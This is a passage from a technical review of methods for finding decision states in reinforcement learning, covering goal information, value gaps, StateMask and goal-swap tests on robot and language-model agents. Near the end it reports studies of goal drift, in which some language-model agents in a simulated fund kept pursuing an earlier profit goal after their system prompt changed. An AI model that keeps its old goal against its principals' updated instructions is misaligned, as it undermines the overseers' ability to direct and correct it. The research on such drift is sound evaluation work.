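In the earlier version, IR-VIC led the count-based bonus by 29 points and InfoBot by 46. In the published version, IR-VIC's score rose by 7 points, while the count-based bonus rose by 30 and InfoBot by 51. The published version selected settings for all the methods on separate validation mazes, which may have helped the weaker ones most. Modhe and colleagues had earlier found this kind of selection impractical for InfoBot in the large rooms, so they used the encoder from the end of its training. Most of IR-VIC's original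 lead therefore seems to reflect how well the other methods had been set up.

Success rates also don't measure speed. IR-VIC's agents earned the highest average reward during training in the large rooms. Quicker routes earned more reward, so these agents reached the target more often, in fewer steps, or both. In the earlier version, they also reached distant rooms sooner than the other agents. These results support the claim that the bonus directed exploration towards useful places.

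It's less clear that those places were useful because they were decision states. The chain of rooms has no forks, so the agent mainly has to find the next doorway. An encoder that scored doorways higher for any reason could help, and the test can't distinguish this from a preference for places where options require different moves.

Modhe and colleagues also marked corners and doorways by hand and gave them a slightly larger count-based bonus. This did no better than counting alone, and they concluded that useful subgoals are hard to specify by hand. But a rectangular room has four corners and, in this kind of maze, only one or two doorways, so most of the extra bonus drew the agent to corners, which have no exit. In the earlier version, the extra was also only 5%, which had worked best in a search that included larger bonuses. A bonus for doorways alone would be a stronger baseline, and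 comparing it with IR-VIC in a maze with real forks would be a better test of decision states.

### Why DIAYN's bonus failed

DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") also learns options without rewards. It trains an agent so that an observer could identify its option from any state along the way, while VIC needs only the final state. Its objective also penalizes the information that actions carry about the option, but the penalty's weight is fixed at 1. When Modhe and colleagues used this action information in place of IR-VIC's score, the resulting bonus almost never led an agent through six large rooms.

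Two VIC options can share a long route and separate near the end without losing reward. Under DIAYN, the agent benefits from separating early because the options can't be distinguished at any step on a shared route. The places where a DIAYN agent's actions depend on the option may therefore have little to do with where a maze branches.

This doesn't explain why the bonus did so much worse than an untrained encoder. DIAYN's action information may have been close to zero in most of the large rooms. The bonus multiplies this information by the count-based term, so the agent would then have had almost no bonus to guide it. In the earlier version of the experiment, an agent without any bonus also scored 0%. If this explanation is right, a map with sharp peaks can make a worse bonus than one with moderate values everywhere, even if the peaks are in sensible places.

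### Bottleneck option learning and other exploration methods

Later work has used information bottlenecks to learn options in more complex environments, though not always to find decision states. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, Kim, Park and Kim (2021) used a method they call IBOL to train simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant, to move in many different ways without rewards.

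IBOL first trains a low-level controller to move the robot in a commanded direction. The controller's reward is the inner product of the command and the resulting change of state, so it is larger when the robot moves further in that direction. A second policy then produces varied sequences of commands. An encoder compresses the states along each resulting path into a code Z, which represents the robot's skill, and a third network learns to reproduce the commands from the current state and Z.

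With C for the command, the objective is the average over steps of

I(Z;Cₜ|Sₜ) − β·I(Z;S₀,…,S_T).

The first term of IBOL's objective rewards the skill code for carrying information about each command, and the second limits how much the code retains about the path. IR-VIC does almost the opposite, because it penalizes the information that each action carries about the option. This rewards an IR-VIC agent for following the same default behaviour under many options. IBOL's bottleneck makes skills simpler to describe, but it doesn't reward the agent for sharing behaviour across skills or for using the skill code in only a few states.

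IBOL's skills revealed more about the robot's final position than those of DIAYN and two other methods, even when all used the same low-level controller. They also worked better as building blocks for new tasks, such as walking to a target. The controller also mattered, since DIAYN learned far more varied movements with it than without it. Kim and colleagues evaluated the skills themselves and did not use peaks in skill information as subgoals or as an exploration bonus, so their experiments neither support nor contradict IR-VIC's.

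IBOL could in principle produce a profile of skill information. Its training uses the ratio of a command's probability given the skill to its probability when the skill is unknown. If the second probability were exact, the average logarithm of this ratio at a state would be a lower bound on the skill information in the command. A high value would be evidence of a decision state, unlike a high score in InfoBot. But Kim and colleagues estimate the second probability by treating all sampled behaviours as equally likely at every state, much as Modhe and colleagues do with options, so the bound can fail in states that only some behaviours reach.

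Other exploration methods do not need decision states. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* extends visit counts within an episode to continuous states, such as camera images, where an agent may never see the same state twice. The method learns which features of a state to compare by predicting the agent's action from the states before and after that action. It achieved the best results at the time on 16 difficult tasks from MiniHack, a collection of grid-based games, without task-specific knowledge. Counting within an episode is therefore a serious alternative to a learned decision-state bonus, and it does not require training in a family of similar mazes first.

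The choice of test environment also affects which bonus looks best. Chen notes in *Understanding Bonus-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that exploration bonuses have solved some very hard games, but that researchers have not adopted them widely because their gains are inconsistent across tasks. The main comparisons of InfoBot and IR-VIC with other bonuses all use chains of rooms, which is too narrow a set of environments to support a general claim about exploration.

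Using only the published description to repeat the experiments in other environments would be difficult. Modhe and colleagues refer readers to their code for further details, but in May 2024 the project's repository, nirbhayjm/irvic, still contained only a notice that the code would be available "soon".

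## Comparison with other ways of finding the states that matter

The exploration experiments did not check whether the high-scoring states were decision states. The InfoBot and IR-VIC papers offer heat maps of the scores as evidence for that. Researchers outside this line of work use quite different rules to find important states, and some have tested their results more thoroughly.

### Heat maps judged by eye

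InfoBot's heat map comes from MiniPacMan. The agent saw the whole maze, and in place of a goal it received the output of an "imagination" module, which simulates and summarizes possible futures. Goyal and colleagues calculated the usual score with the module's output as g. They wrote that the agent should "ideally" use this output only at decision states, but did not list the maze's decision states or count how many appeared on the map.

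The map is hard to interpret because the "goal" here is the module's output, which is a prediction rather than an objective. If the simulation were deterministic, the state would determine the output, so the goal information would be zero in every cell and the score would consist entirely of mismatch. With a random simulation, the code would contain some information, but only about how the simulated futures happened to turn out.

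Modhe and colleagues drew maps for a grid of four rooms and for a maze, each at two values of β. Some states stood out at β = 0.001, but less so at β = 1, where the options sometimes collapse. They also found that IR-VIC's map of the maze had sharper peaks than DIAYN's, though sharp peaks can be in the wrong places.

All these maps use a scale from 0 to 1. If Modhe and colleagues scaled each map separately, a map whose highest value was 0.02 nats would look as vivid as one whose highest value was 2 nats. The transfer experiments used β = 0.01 and chains of rooms, but none of the published maps show that setting or those mazes. Modhe and colleagues say the states they found "match our assessments" of where decision states should be, but they don't report writing down those assessments before they saw the maps.

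### What a scored test would need

A scored test needs a list of decision states that does not depend on the map. In a small maze, researchers can make this list from the trained policy's exact goal information, as long as they choose the threshold before they look at the scores. The maze should include both forks in open space and doorways with only one way onwards, because otherwise a map that only highlighted doorways could pass.

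One suitable score is the probability that a randomly chosen decision state ranks above a randomly chosen other state. An arbitrary map would score about 50% and a perfect one 100%. The score depends only on the ranking, so rescaling the map does not change it. Modhe and colleagues' untrained encoder and hand-marked corners and doorways would be good baselines. The results should also cover every training run at several values of β, since a single good map could be due to chance.

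A high score would show that the map matches the policy's action probabilities, but testing whether the states on the map affect what the agent achieves requires interfering with the agent's behaviour in those states.

### The value gap between moves

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to trust a robot. They call a state critical if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the robot's future reward. Their main rule is

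max Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over all actions > t,

where Q(s,a) is the reward the agent can expect after action a, and t is a threshold chosen by the researcher.

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in the same year, selects short clips of an agent's behaviour to show to people. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline in a user study, gives the HIGHLIGHTS rule as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. This can differ a lot from Huang and colleagues' rule. If one of four moves loses 20 points and the others lose nothing, the gap is 20 under HIGHLIGHTS and 5 under Huang and colleagues' rule.

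Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people judge an agent. They trained two driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 time steps and one per 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute recording. Those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy, and the other two groups were not. Those who saw critical states also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but this difference was not statistically significant.

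This shows that the selected states are informative to people, but not that the selection is correct, because the Q-values are the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. Huang and colleagues made use of such errors. Two of the worse policy's critical states were false alarms, which could warn a viewer that the agent had learned the task incorrectly. Their ground truth is the set of states that a human expert considers critical. In an earlier study with the game Pong, 72 people agreed on which two of six states were critical. Human judgement suits a study of trust, but it can't identify unexpected places where an agent uses its goal.

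A large value gap can also occur where the right move is obvious. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the HIGHLIGHTS rule to a version of MiniPacMan. When the task was to eat, the states it marked as important had Pac-Man right next to the food, because eating it was worth much more than moving away. According to the paper, one would not expect Pac-Man to need guidance there.

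But small gaps between the Q-values of actions can add up. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) contrasts a step into a hole in the game FrozenLake, which loses all future reward, with environments where every action has nearly the same value. It points out that an agent can still lose a lot over time by repeatedly choosing slightly worse actions, because each Q-value is calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on.

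### Randomizing the agent's moves

A more direct way to find out whether an action matters is to replace it and see how the reward changes. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to do this. At each step, the network either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. It learns to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the total reward close to the original. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. The method needs to observe the agent's inputs and actions, but not its value function or weights.

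The paper also includes a test adapted from an earlier method called EDGE. Each explanation method ranks the steps of an episode by importance, and the ranking is used to select a continuous stretch of important steps. The agent acts randomly during that stretch, then finishes the episode normally. The more the reward changes, the higher the method's score. Cheng and colleagues ran the test on 500 episodes in each of ten games, with stretches covering 10% to 40% of an episode. StateMask scored highest in every game and at every length.

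The test favours StateMask because the test and StateMask both measure importance by randomizing actions. The comparison also leaves out the published value-gap rules. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues for a baseline that ranks states by their value V(s), but both of those methods use differences between action values. V(s) can be high next to the goal even if the agent has only one sensible move there. Another baseline, the "lazy gap", subtracts the average action value from the highest and is much closer to Huang and colleagues' rule.

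Cheng and colleagues also used each method to choose which 10% of steps to attack. In Pong, attacks guided by StateMask lowered the agent's winning rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE, 36 for the lazy gap and 0.4 for V(s). In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, StateMask's lead over the best rival was no larger than the variation between runs. The attacks are still useful evidence because they measure how the chosen steps affect the agent's performance, which a heat map can't show.

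Cheng and colleagues mention that StateMask can miss important steps if one raises the reward and another lowers it, since randomizing both may leave the total unchanged. *RICE* (2024) later used an improved StateMask to choose critical states from which an agent can restart its training and explore.

Some methods find important states without interfering with the agent. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from video, then hides frames to find which ones the prediction depends on. This method needs no labelled critical states, but a frame can predict the reward without showing a choice. For example, a frame of an agent that has just fallen off a cliff predicts a low reward.

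### A fee for leaving the default

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, give the agent an additional "lazy" action, which lets a fixed default policy choose the move. The agent pays a penalty whenever it chooses the move itself. It therefore does best to take control only where

max Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) under the default policy > the fee,

with Q including any fees the agent will pay later. The left-hand side is the lazy gap. If the default policy picks moves uniformly at random, this is the same quantity as in Huang and colleagues' rule.

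The idea resembles InfoBot's penalty, since both agents depart from a default only when the benefit outweighs the penalty. But the lazy agent's penalty is the same for any action it chooses, while InfoBot's is greater for larger departures. InfoBot's default also comes from the agent's own behaviour, whereas the researcher provides the lazy agent's default policy. If that policy is random, the lazy agent has to take control to avoid a cliff, even though it would avoid the cliff whatever its goal was.

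### Low entropy and high entropy

Under Huang and colleagues' second rule, a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's actions there is below a threshold. If the agent strongly prefers a few actions, the choice is presumably important. This only works if the agent acts randomly where its choice doesn't matter, and an agent trained purely for reward may be nearly deterministic everywhere, so they trained their agents with an entropy bonus. Even so, they found the value gap more reliable, because a policy can gain entropy through quirks of the environment, such as limits that make different actions have the same effect.

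Recent work on language models uses the opposite rule. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of these probabilities while Qwen3-8B solved problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of more than a million tokens, about half had entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had entropy above 0.672. (With the usual natural logarithms, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss.) Average entropy was highest for words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", and lowest for word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often begin a new line of reasoning.

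They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the other, low-entropy tokens. Raising it at the low-entropy tokens could make the model write nonsense, while raising it at forking tokens did much less harm. This suggests the choice of a low-entropy token often matters a lot. A wrong digit in a formula can ruin a solution even though the model was nearly certain which digit to write, so the value gap there would be large.

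Wang and colleagues also used forking tokens in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B scored 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 and 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 when trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than when trained on all tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the two methods gave similar results. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

The training method explains why dropping most tokens does little harm. If the model chose a token with probability p, the gradient for that token's own score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.999 contributes almost nothing, whatever its role in the argument. This doesn't explain why the larger model improved. The results show that high-entropy tokens are useful for learning, but not that each one is a real fork, since a model that gives "thus" and "so" similar probabilities may continue with the same argument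 either way.

For a goal-conditioned agent, the entropy of the default policy includes both goal information and any randomness that remains once the goal is known. A rule that selects high-entropy states can't separate the two, and Wang and colleagues' model has no separate goal input that would make this possible.

### Four cells compared

These criteria give different results in a small maze. The goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent loses 1 point for every move, including a move into a wall, which leaves it where it is. It starts in the south-west corner of a 2×2 room whose exit is north of the north-east corner. North and east are equally good first moves whichever side the goal is on, and the agent picks between them at random.

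A ledge lies beyond the exit, with a wall to the west and a cliff to the east. A fall ends the episode and leaves the agent 20 points below the best route. The fork north of the ledge has a corridor on each side, each leading to one of the goals. If the agent takes the wrong corridor, it has to step back out and loses 2 points.

In a second version of the maze, doors in the corridors lock behind the agent, so a wrong turn loses the agent 20 points. For each cell, the table gives the number of points that depend on the agent's next move according to each rule, assuming that the agent continues as well as it can after that move.

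| Cell | Best minus average move | Best minus worst move | Loss from a random different move | Entropy when the goal is known | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the room | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ledge | 5.75 | 20 | 7.67 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fork with open corridors | 1.25 | 2 | 1.67 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Fork with locking doors | 5.75 | 20 | 7.67 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

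The ledge and the fork with locking doors have identical values in every column about stakes, so no threshold on the value gap or on the effect of a random move could separate them. Goal information does separate them, because the agent on the ledge goes north for both goals and its move therefore carries no goal information. But goal information can't separate the two forks, although the penalty for a wrong turn is ten times as large at one as at the other.

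High entropy picks out only the corner, where the choice makes no difference to either goal. Low entropy picks out the ledge and both forks. Huang and colleagues' entropy bonus would make the agent more random at the open fork, where mistakes matter little, but entropy would still not distinguish the ledge from the locking doors. The entropy of the default policy is 1 bit at both forks, but it is also 1 bit at the corner.

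### Combining goal information with stakes

The choice of rule depends on the purpose. Someone supervising a robot needs to know about the ledge, because a mistake there is serious whatever the goal, and the value gap or a randomization test will find it. Someone looking for places where a language model's output could go in several directions can start where entropy is high. Goal information is a reasonable guide for exploration, because the open fork may be as useful as the one with locking doors when both lead to new parts of the maze.

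Neither goal information nor the value gap is enough to find where the agent's goal changes how well it does. A better measure is the reward the agent would lose by following its default policy for one step:

L(s) = Σ p(g|s) Σ [π(a|s,g) − π0(a|s)]·Q(s,a,g), summed over goals g and actions a,

where Q(s,a,g) is the reward the agent can expect under goal g if it takes action a and then returns to its usual policy.

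L is zero in the corner and on the ledge, because the agent's policy there is the same for both goals. At a fork, the default policy takes the wrong turn half the time, so L is 1 point with open corridors and 10 points with locking doors. Only L ranks the fork with locking doors above all the other cells. L is also the lazy gap when the agent chooses the best move and its default is its own policy averaged over goals.

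L can be large only if both goal information and the value gap are. Let R be the largest difference between the best and worst action for any goal. Pinsker's inequality then implies that

L(s) ≤ R·√(I(A;G|S=s)/2), with goal information in nats.

At the fork with locking doors, R is 20 and goal information is 0.69 nats, so the limit is 11.8 points. The true value is 10.

InfoBot's penalty already reflects the stakes to some extent, since it would reduce goal information much more at the open fork than at the fork with locking doors. But the penalty changes the agent's behaviour, whereas L can be measured on an agent that someone else has trained.

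Measuring L does not require a value function either. The default policy is an average over goals, so drawing a move from it is the same as giving the agent a random goal for one step. An experimenter can let the agent reach a state, replace its goal with a random one for one move, then restore the original goal and record how much reward the agent loses. If the average loss is negative, the agent would do better to ignore its goal in that state.

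L is low for any single choice that the agent can undo, because the agent is free to correct itself immediately afterwards. Ten open forks in a row would each have L = 1, although an agent that followed its default at all of them would lose at least 10 points on average. To measure this combined loss, the default has to replace the agent's choices for more than one step.

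## Testing a trained agent by changing its goal

Giving an agent a random goal for one move shows how much knowing its real goal helps it in a single state. A similar test across many states gives the whole goal-information profile of an agent that someone else trained without the penalty. The only requirement is that the agent receives its goal as an input. It doesn't need retraining, which could change which states are its decision states.

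### Computing the profile without an encoder

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent under every goal and record the states it visits, including the contents of its memory if it has one.
2. At each recorded state, evaluate the policy once for every goal, changing nothing but the goal.
3. Average the action probabilities over goals to get the default policy.
4. Compute the KL divergence of each goal's action probabilities from the default policy, and average over goals.

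Testing 1,000 recorded states with eight goals each takes 8,000 evaluations of the network and no further moves in the environment. The action probabilities go straight into the formula for goal information, so there is no error from a mismatch between a code and its reference distribution. All goals have equal weight because the aim is to see what changing the goal does. The default policy is harder to calculate for continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints. Strouse and colleagues suggest approximating it with a Gaussian, which gives an upper bound on goal information rather than the exact value.

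They have also done the exact calculation on a small scale. Their maps of the open 5×5 grid include an agent trained on reward alone and show its KL divergence from the default policy, in bits, at every cell for each of the two goals. Extending this to large networks with many goals is a proposal, as is the causal check described next.

### Changing the goal only in selected states

The profile describes the agent's next move, but that move may have no effect on where the agent ends up. To test this, an experimenter can select the highest-scoring states and run new episodes, replacing the agent's goal with a different one only while it is in one of those states. The experimenter then does the same with an equal number of low-scoring states, and compares both sets of final outcomes with those of runs in which the goal never changes. The experimenter should choose two sets of states that the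 agent visits about equally often, because a goal change that applies to more steps has more chances to affect the outcome.

For an agent without memory, the effect of swapping the goal is predictable at low-scoring states. If goal information is exactly zero at a state, the policy there is the same under every goal, so a swap changes nothing. If it is low, Pinsker's inequality limits the change. At 0.01 nats, replacing the goal with a random one changes the probability of any given move by at most 7 percentage points on average. With exact scores, testing low-scoring states is therefore mainly a check for mistakes in the calculation. The outcome is no longer guaranteed if the scores come from an encoder, as InfoBot's do, or if the agent has a memory in which the wrong goal can persist.

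The high-scoring half is informative in either case. An agent may reverse its move on the next step, or both moves may lead to the same place.

### A corridor with three junctions

Suppose a corridor splits into a left and a right passage that soon rejoin, and this happens three times in a row. Each passage contains a token, and the goal specifies which token to collect at each junction. There are eight equally likely goals, from LLL (left every time) to RRR. The agent sees only its position, has no memory, and always takes the correct passage.

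At each junction, half the goals require a left turn and half a right turn, so goal information is 1 bit there and zero everywhere else. The total is 3 bits, the amount needed to identify one of eight goals.

Now suppose the agent's goal is LRL and an experimenter replaces it with RLR in certain places.

| Where the goal is RLR instead of LRL | Tokens the agent collects |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | LRL |
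| First junction only | RRL |
| Second junction only | LLL |
| Third junction only | LRR |
| All three junctions | RLR |
| Everywhere except the junctions | LRL |

Swapping the goal only at the second junction changes only the second turn. The agent then collects LLL, which is neither its original goal nor the replacement, RLR. An experimenter who checked only whether the agent achieved RLR would wrongly conclude that the swap had no effect.

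The result also depends on how the replacement goal is chosen. At any one junction, a goal drawn at random from all eight requires the same turn as the original goal half the time, so swapping the goal only there changes the outcome in only half the episodes. If one random goal replaces the original at all three junctions, the outcome changes in seven episodes out of eight.

This example works neatly because the passages rejoin. In a branching maze with eight exits, a wrong turn at the second junction would take the agent into a part of the maze that does not contain its exit. If its original goal were then restored, the agent might turn around and reach the right exit. But if doors had locked behind it, it would be somewhere it had never been with that goal during training, and its next move would be hard to predict.

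### Memory that already holds the goal

An agent might read its goal at the first step, store it in memory and ignore the goal input from then on. In the corridor, its actions would still depend on the goal at all three junctions. But changing the input at the second junction would have no effect, because the memory would still contain the old goal. The four-step procedure would give 0 bits there.

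Modhe and colleagues prevented a similar leak by keeping memory out of the network that chooses actions, but doing this to a trained agent would change its behaviour. One alternative is to rerun the network on the recorded observations, giving it the new goal from the first step. Its memory then contains the new goal by the second junction, and the calculation gives 1 bit again. Comparing this with the result of changing only the current input shows how much of the goal's effect comes through memory.

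The recorded observations also show the agent's earlier moves, so the replacement goal should agree with them. For example, if an agent with the goal LRL has gone left at the first junction, its goal could be changed to LLL, but a goal starting with R would conflict with that first move.

### Robots in scenes where training never required the goal

The largest experiments resembling a goal swap use vision-language-action models, networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests such models in simulated scenes from their training, but gives the robot a different instruction that is also feasible there. These scenes and instructions were rarely or never paired in training. The test has 50 tasks, and the table shows average success rates.

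| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old training task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These models depend heavily on their instructions in some scenes and very little in others. In LIBERO-Goal, a standard set of tasks, several tasks share the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. There the three models succeeded 96% to 98% of the time with an instruction and only 3% to 10% without one. If a swap fails in an unfamiliar combination of scene and goal, the failure is better evidence of how the network generalizes than of how it uses its goal on tasks it knows.

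Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to a limit on goal information:

I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S).

Once the scene is known, an action can't add more information about the goal than the amount still unknown. If every scene in the training data has only one instruction, nothing about the goal is still unknown, so the recorded actions add no information about it. Lian and colleagues also trained a model without any instructions, which succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, almost as often as the same kind of model with instructions (47.8%). On LIBERO-Goal, the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model with them.

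They argue that this limit prevents a model from learning to depend on its instruction. But the limit applies to the training data, and doesn't determine what the finished network will do with an instruction it has never received in that scene. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions, it usually grasped the object from training but sometimes grasped the one in the instruction, so the new words had some effect. Removing the training object from the scene doubled the average success rate of the three models, from 20% to 40%.

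Training data can also reduce the problem. *CAST* (2025) describes adding "counterfactual labels", which give a robot model examples of other instructions it could have followed in the same situation. When extra objects made the task impossible to guess from the image, the model trained with these labels succeeded about twice as often as one trained without them.

Even when a swap changes the robot's movements, the robot may not be pursuing the new goal. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that two kinds of robot model were sensitive to language and tracked objects visually, but chose the wrong actions. The paper attributes this to a learned link between an instruction and a particular movement. If someone exchanged two objects, such a robot could repeat the movement that used to be correct. Its goal information would still be high, because different instructions produce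 different movements. A goal-swap test should therefore record whether the agent achieves the new goal, preferably with the objects in several arrangements.

### Different words for the same goal

When goals are sentences, two of them can differ in wording and ask for the same thing. Let W be the exact wording and G the task it describes. Because the wording determines the task, the information in the action splits into two parts:

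I(A;W|S) = I(A;G|S) + I(A;W|G,S).

The first part is goal information, and the second is the effect of wording among sentences that mean the same thing. An experimenter who treats every sentence as a separate goal measures the sum of the two and could mistake sensitivity to phrasing for a decision state. With several paraphrases of each goal, the experimenter can calculate the two parts separately.

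*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes a related comparison inside two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted relatively little to abstract rephrasing and strongly to words about direction, as they should if the directions changed the task. They also reacted strongly to an empty instruction. However, an empty instruction is a poor substitute for the default policy, because it is not another goal and the reaction may only mean that the input was unfamiliar.

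As in the T-maze, the result depends on which goals the experimenter includes and how often each occurs. Unequal numbers of paraphrases can distort it without anyone noticing. If nine out of ten equally weighted instructions mean "left", goal information at a junction falls from 1 bit to 0.47. A published profile should therefore list the goals used.

### A language model in a grid world

Language-model agents usually receive their goal as text, so it is easy to change. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells. At each step the model received a text map of the whole grid, reasoned about it, and chose one of four moves. The prompt did not include earlier moves.

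By the time a model like this finishes reasoning, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the move it has settled on, which makes its profile difficult to compute. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the model ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each move.

Counting overestimates goal information when samples are small. If an agent ignored its goal and moved at random in four directions, ten samples for each of eight goals would still give an estimate of about 0.19 bits on average. An experimenter can estimate this error by shuffling the goal labels among the sampled moves and repeating the calculation.

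Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with optimal ones, but did not calculate goal information. In one test, they swapped the starting position and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, the swap had no statistically significant effect on the success rate or the share of optimal moves. To succeed in both versions, the model has to travel in opposite directions, so its moves must depend on where the goal is. However, the swap changes the starting position as well as the goal, so it doesn't show how the model's move in a given cell would change if only the goal changed.

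Arghal and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to look for this dependence inside the network. In 7×7 grids, they moved either the goal or the agent so that the best move changed, and kept only cases where the model chose correctly both times. They then used activation patching, which copies the network's internal values from one run into another. Copying the values from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them from all layers did change it when the values were those for the text of the grid or for the position just before the answer. In 144 control runs where the best move was the same in both versions, patching never changed the model's choice. These results suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers. Replacing the goal in the prompt is therefore a more dependable way to change the goal than editing one part of the network.

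The same model also had a tendency that changing its goal might not reveal. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. If the model moves towards the key equally often whatever its goal, this tendency is part of the default policy and adds nothing to goal information.

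### When the transcript reveals the goal

Suppose the three-junction corridor has only two possible goals, LLL and RRR. Goal information is 1 bit at each junction for an agent that sees only its position. But if the state includes a record of earlier turns, the first turn reveals the goal. Goal information, weighted by visits, is then 1 bit at the first junction and 0 at the other two. Changing the goal when the agent reaches the second junction may still reverse its turn there.

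Most language-model agents are in this situation. Their goal is usually in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the text they receive, and the rest of the text is a transcript of everything they have done so far. If the transcript makes one of two goals 99% certain, the limit used by Lian and colleagues is 0.08 bits of goal information. An agent at that limit could still do the exact opposite if someone changed its goal. Records of ordinary runs can't show whether it would, so the experimenter has to change the goal in the prompt and keep the transcript the same.

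*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test in a simulated investment fund. Each model traded shares for 15 steps with the goal of maximizing profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimizing carbon emissions, left the transcript as it was, and let the model continue for 10 more steps. They counted a run as a switch if the average drift from the profit goal over those 10 steps was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that all the money is in low-emission shares.

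GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. In ordinary runs, all these models' purchases would have revealed their goal well before step 15, so their goal information given the transcript would have been close to zero. The swap shows that some models were still following the prompt, while the others were mostly following their own past behaviour.

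Throughout the simulation, the models received news and messages that opposed their current goal, so when the goal changed to reducing emissions, the messages began to favour profit. A model that failed to switch goals could have been following its transcript, the new messages, or both. Repeating the test without the messages would separate these explanations. Menon and colleagues also tested the change in only one direction.

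In the reverse experiment, the goal stayed the same and the transcript changed. The models continued a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had drifted away from the profit goal over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although they had followed the goal when they started from scratch. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a similar experiment with a hospital waiting list, most models returned to the goal, so the transcript's influence depends on the task.

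In *Technical Report*, an earlier study with the same trading simulation, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why the transcript has this influence. They had four models pursue profit temporarily before returning to their main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more the models kept pursuing profit afterwards. In nearly every case, the models drifted much less when a meaningless message of the same length replaced that phase. But when they replaced only the model's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that models drift more because they copy the pattern of their earlier replies than because the goal is far back in the text. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

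They also ran complete simulations with each of the two goals. When the prompt simply stated the goal, pressure from messages reduced the share of the budget that models invested in line with it by 51 to 93 percentage points for the profit goal and 25 to 37 points for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" significantly reduced this drift in every case. Wording therefore had a large effect even though the task was nominally the same. If a test swaps a plainly worded goal for an emphatic one, its results will mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the goal.

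Swapping the goal can also give misleading results if copies of the old goal remain elsewhere in the text. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. The Gemini models had readily switched goals when the system prompt changed, but in this test they mostly followed the user. An experimenter who rewrites only the system prompt might conclude that such a model ignores its goal, when it is following a second copy. The model's own remarks, such as a plan to "maximize profit this quarter", can act as further copies.

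None of these studies measured which steps depend on the goal. To measure this, one could take a recorded transcript, change the goal in the prompt at one step, sample several actions under each goal, and repeat this at every step, always starting from the original transcript. With 30 steps, two goals and ten samples per goal, this takes 600 calls to the model. One could then start new runs, changing the goal only at the steps where the actions differed most between goals, or only at an equal number of steps where they differed little, and compare the final investments. In these runs, any explanation the model writes under the changed goal should be left out of the transcript. Otherwise the model could read it at later steps, and the changed goal would influence those steps too.

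## Agents whose objective is not given as an input

A goal swap needs an input to change, and many trained agents have none. An agent that learns a single game always earns reward for the same thing, and whatever it has learned to pursue is fixed in its weights. Its goal variable G then has only one possible value, so the entropy H(G) is zero, and

0 ≤ I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S) ≤ H(G) = 0.

Goal information is zero in every state for an agent with a single fixed goal, however purposeful the agent is. If the goal in the T-maze is always on the left, a trained agent turns left at the junction every time. The agent's default policy is its policy averaged over goals, and with only one goal the two are identical. An agent that moved at random would also have zero goal information in every state.

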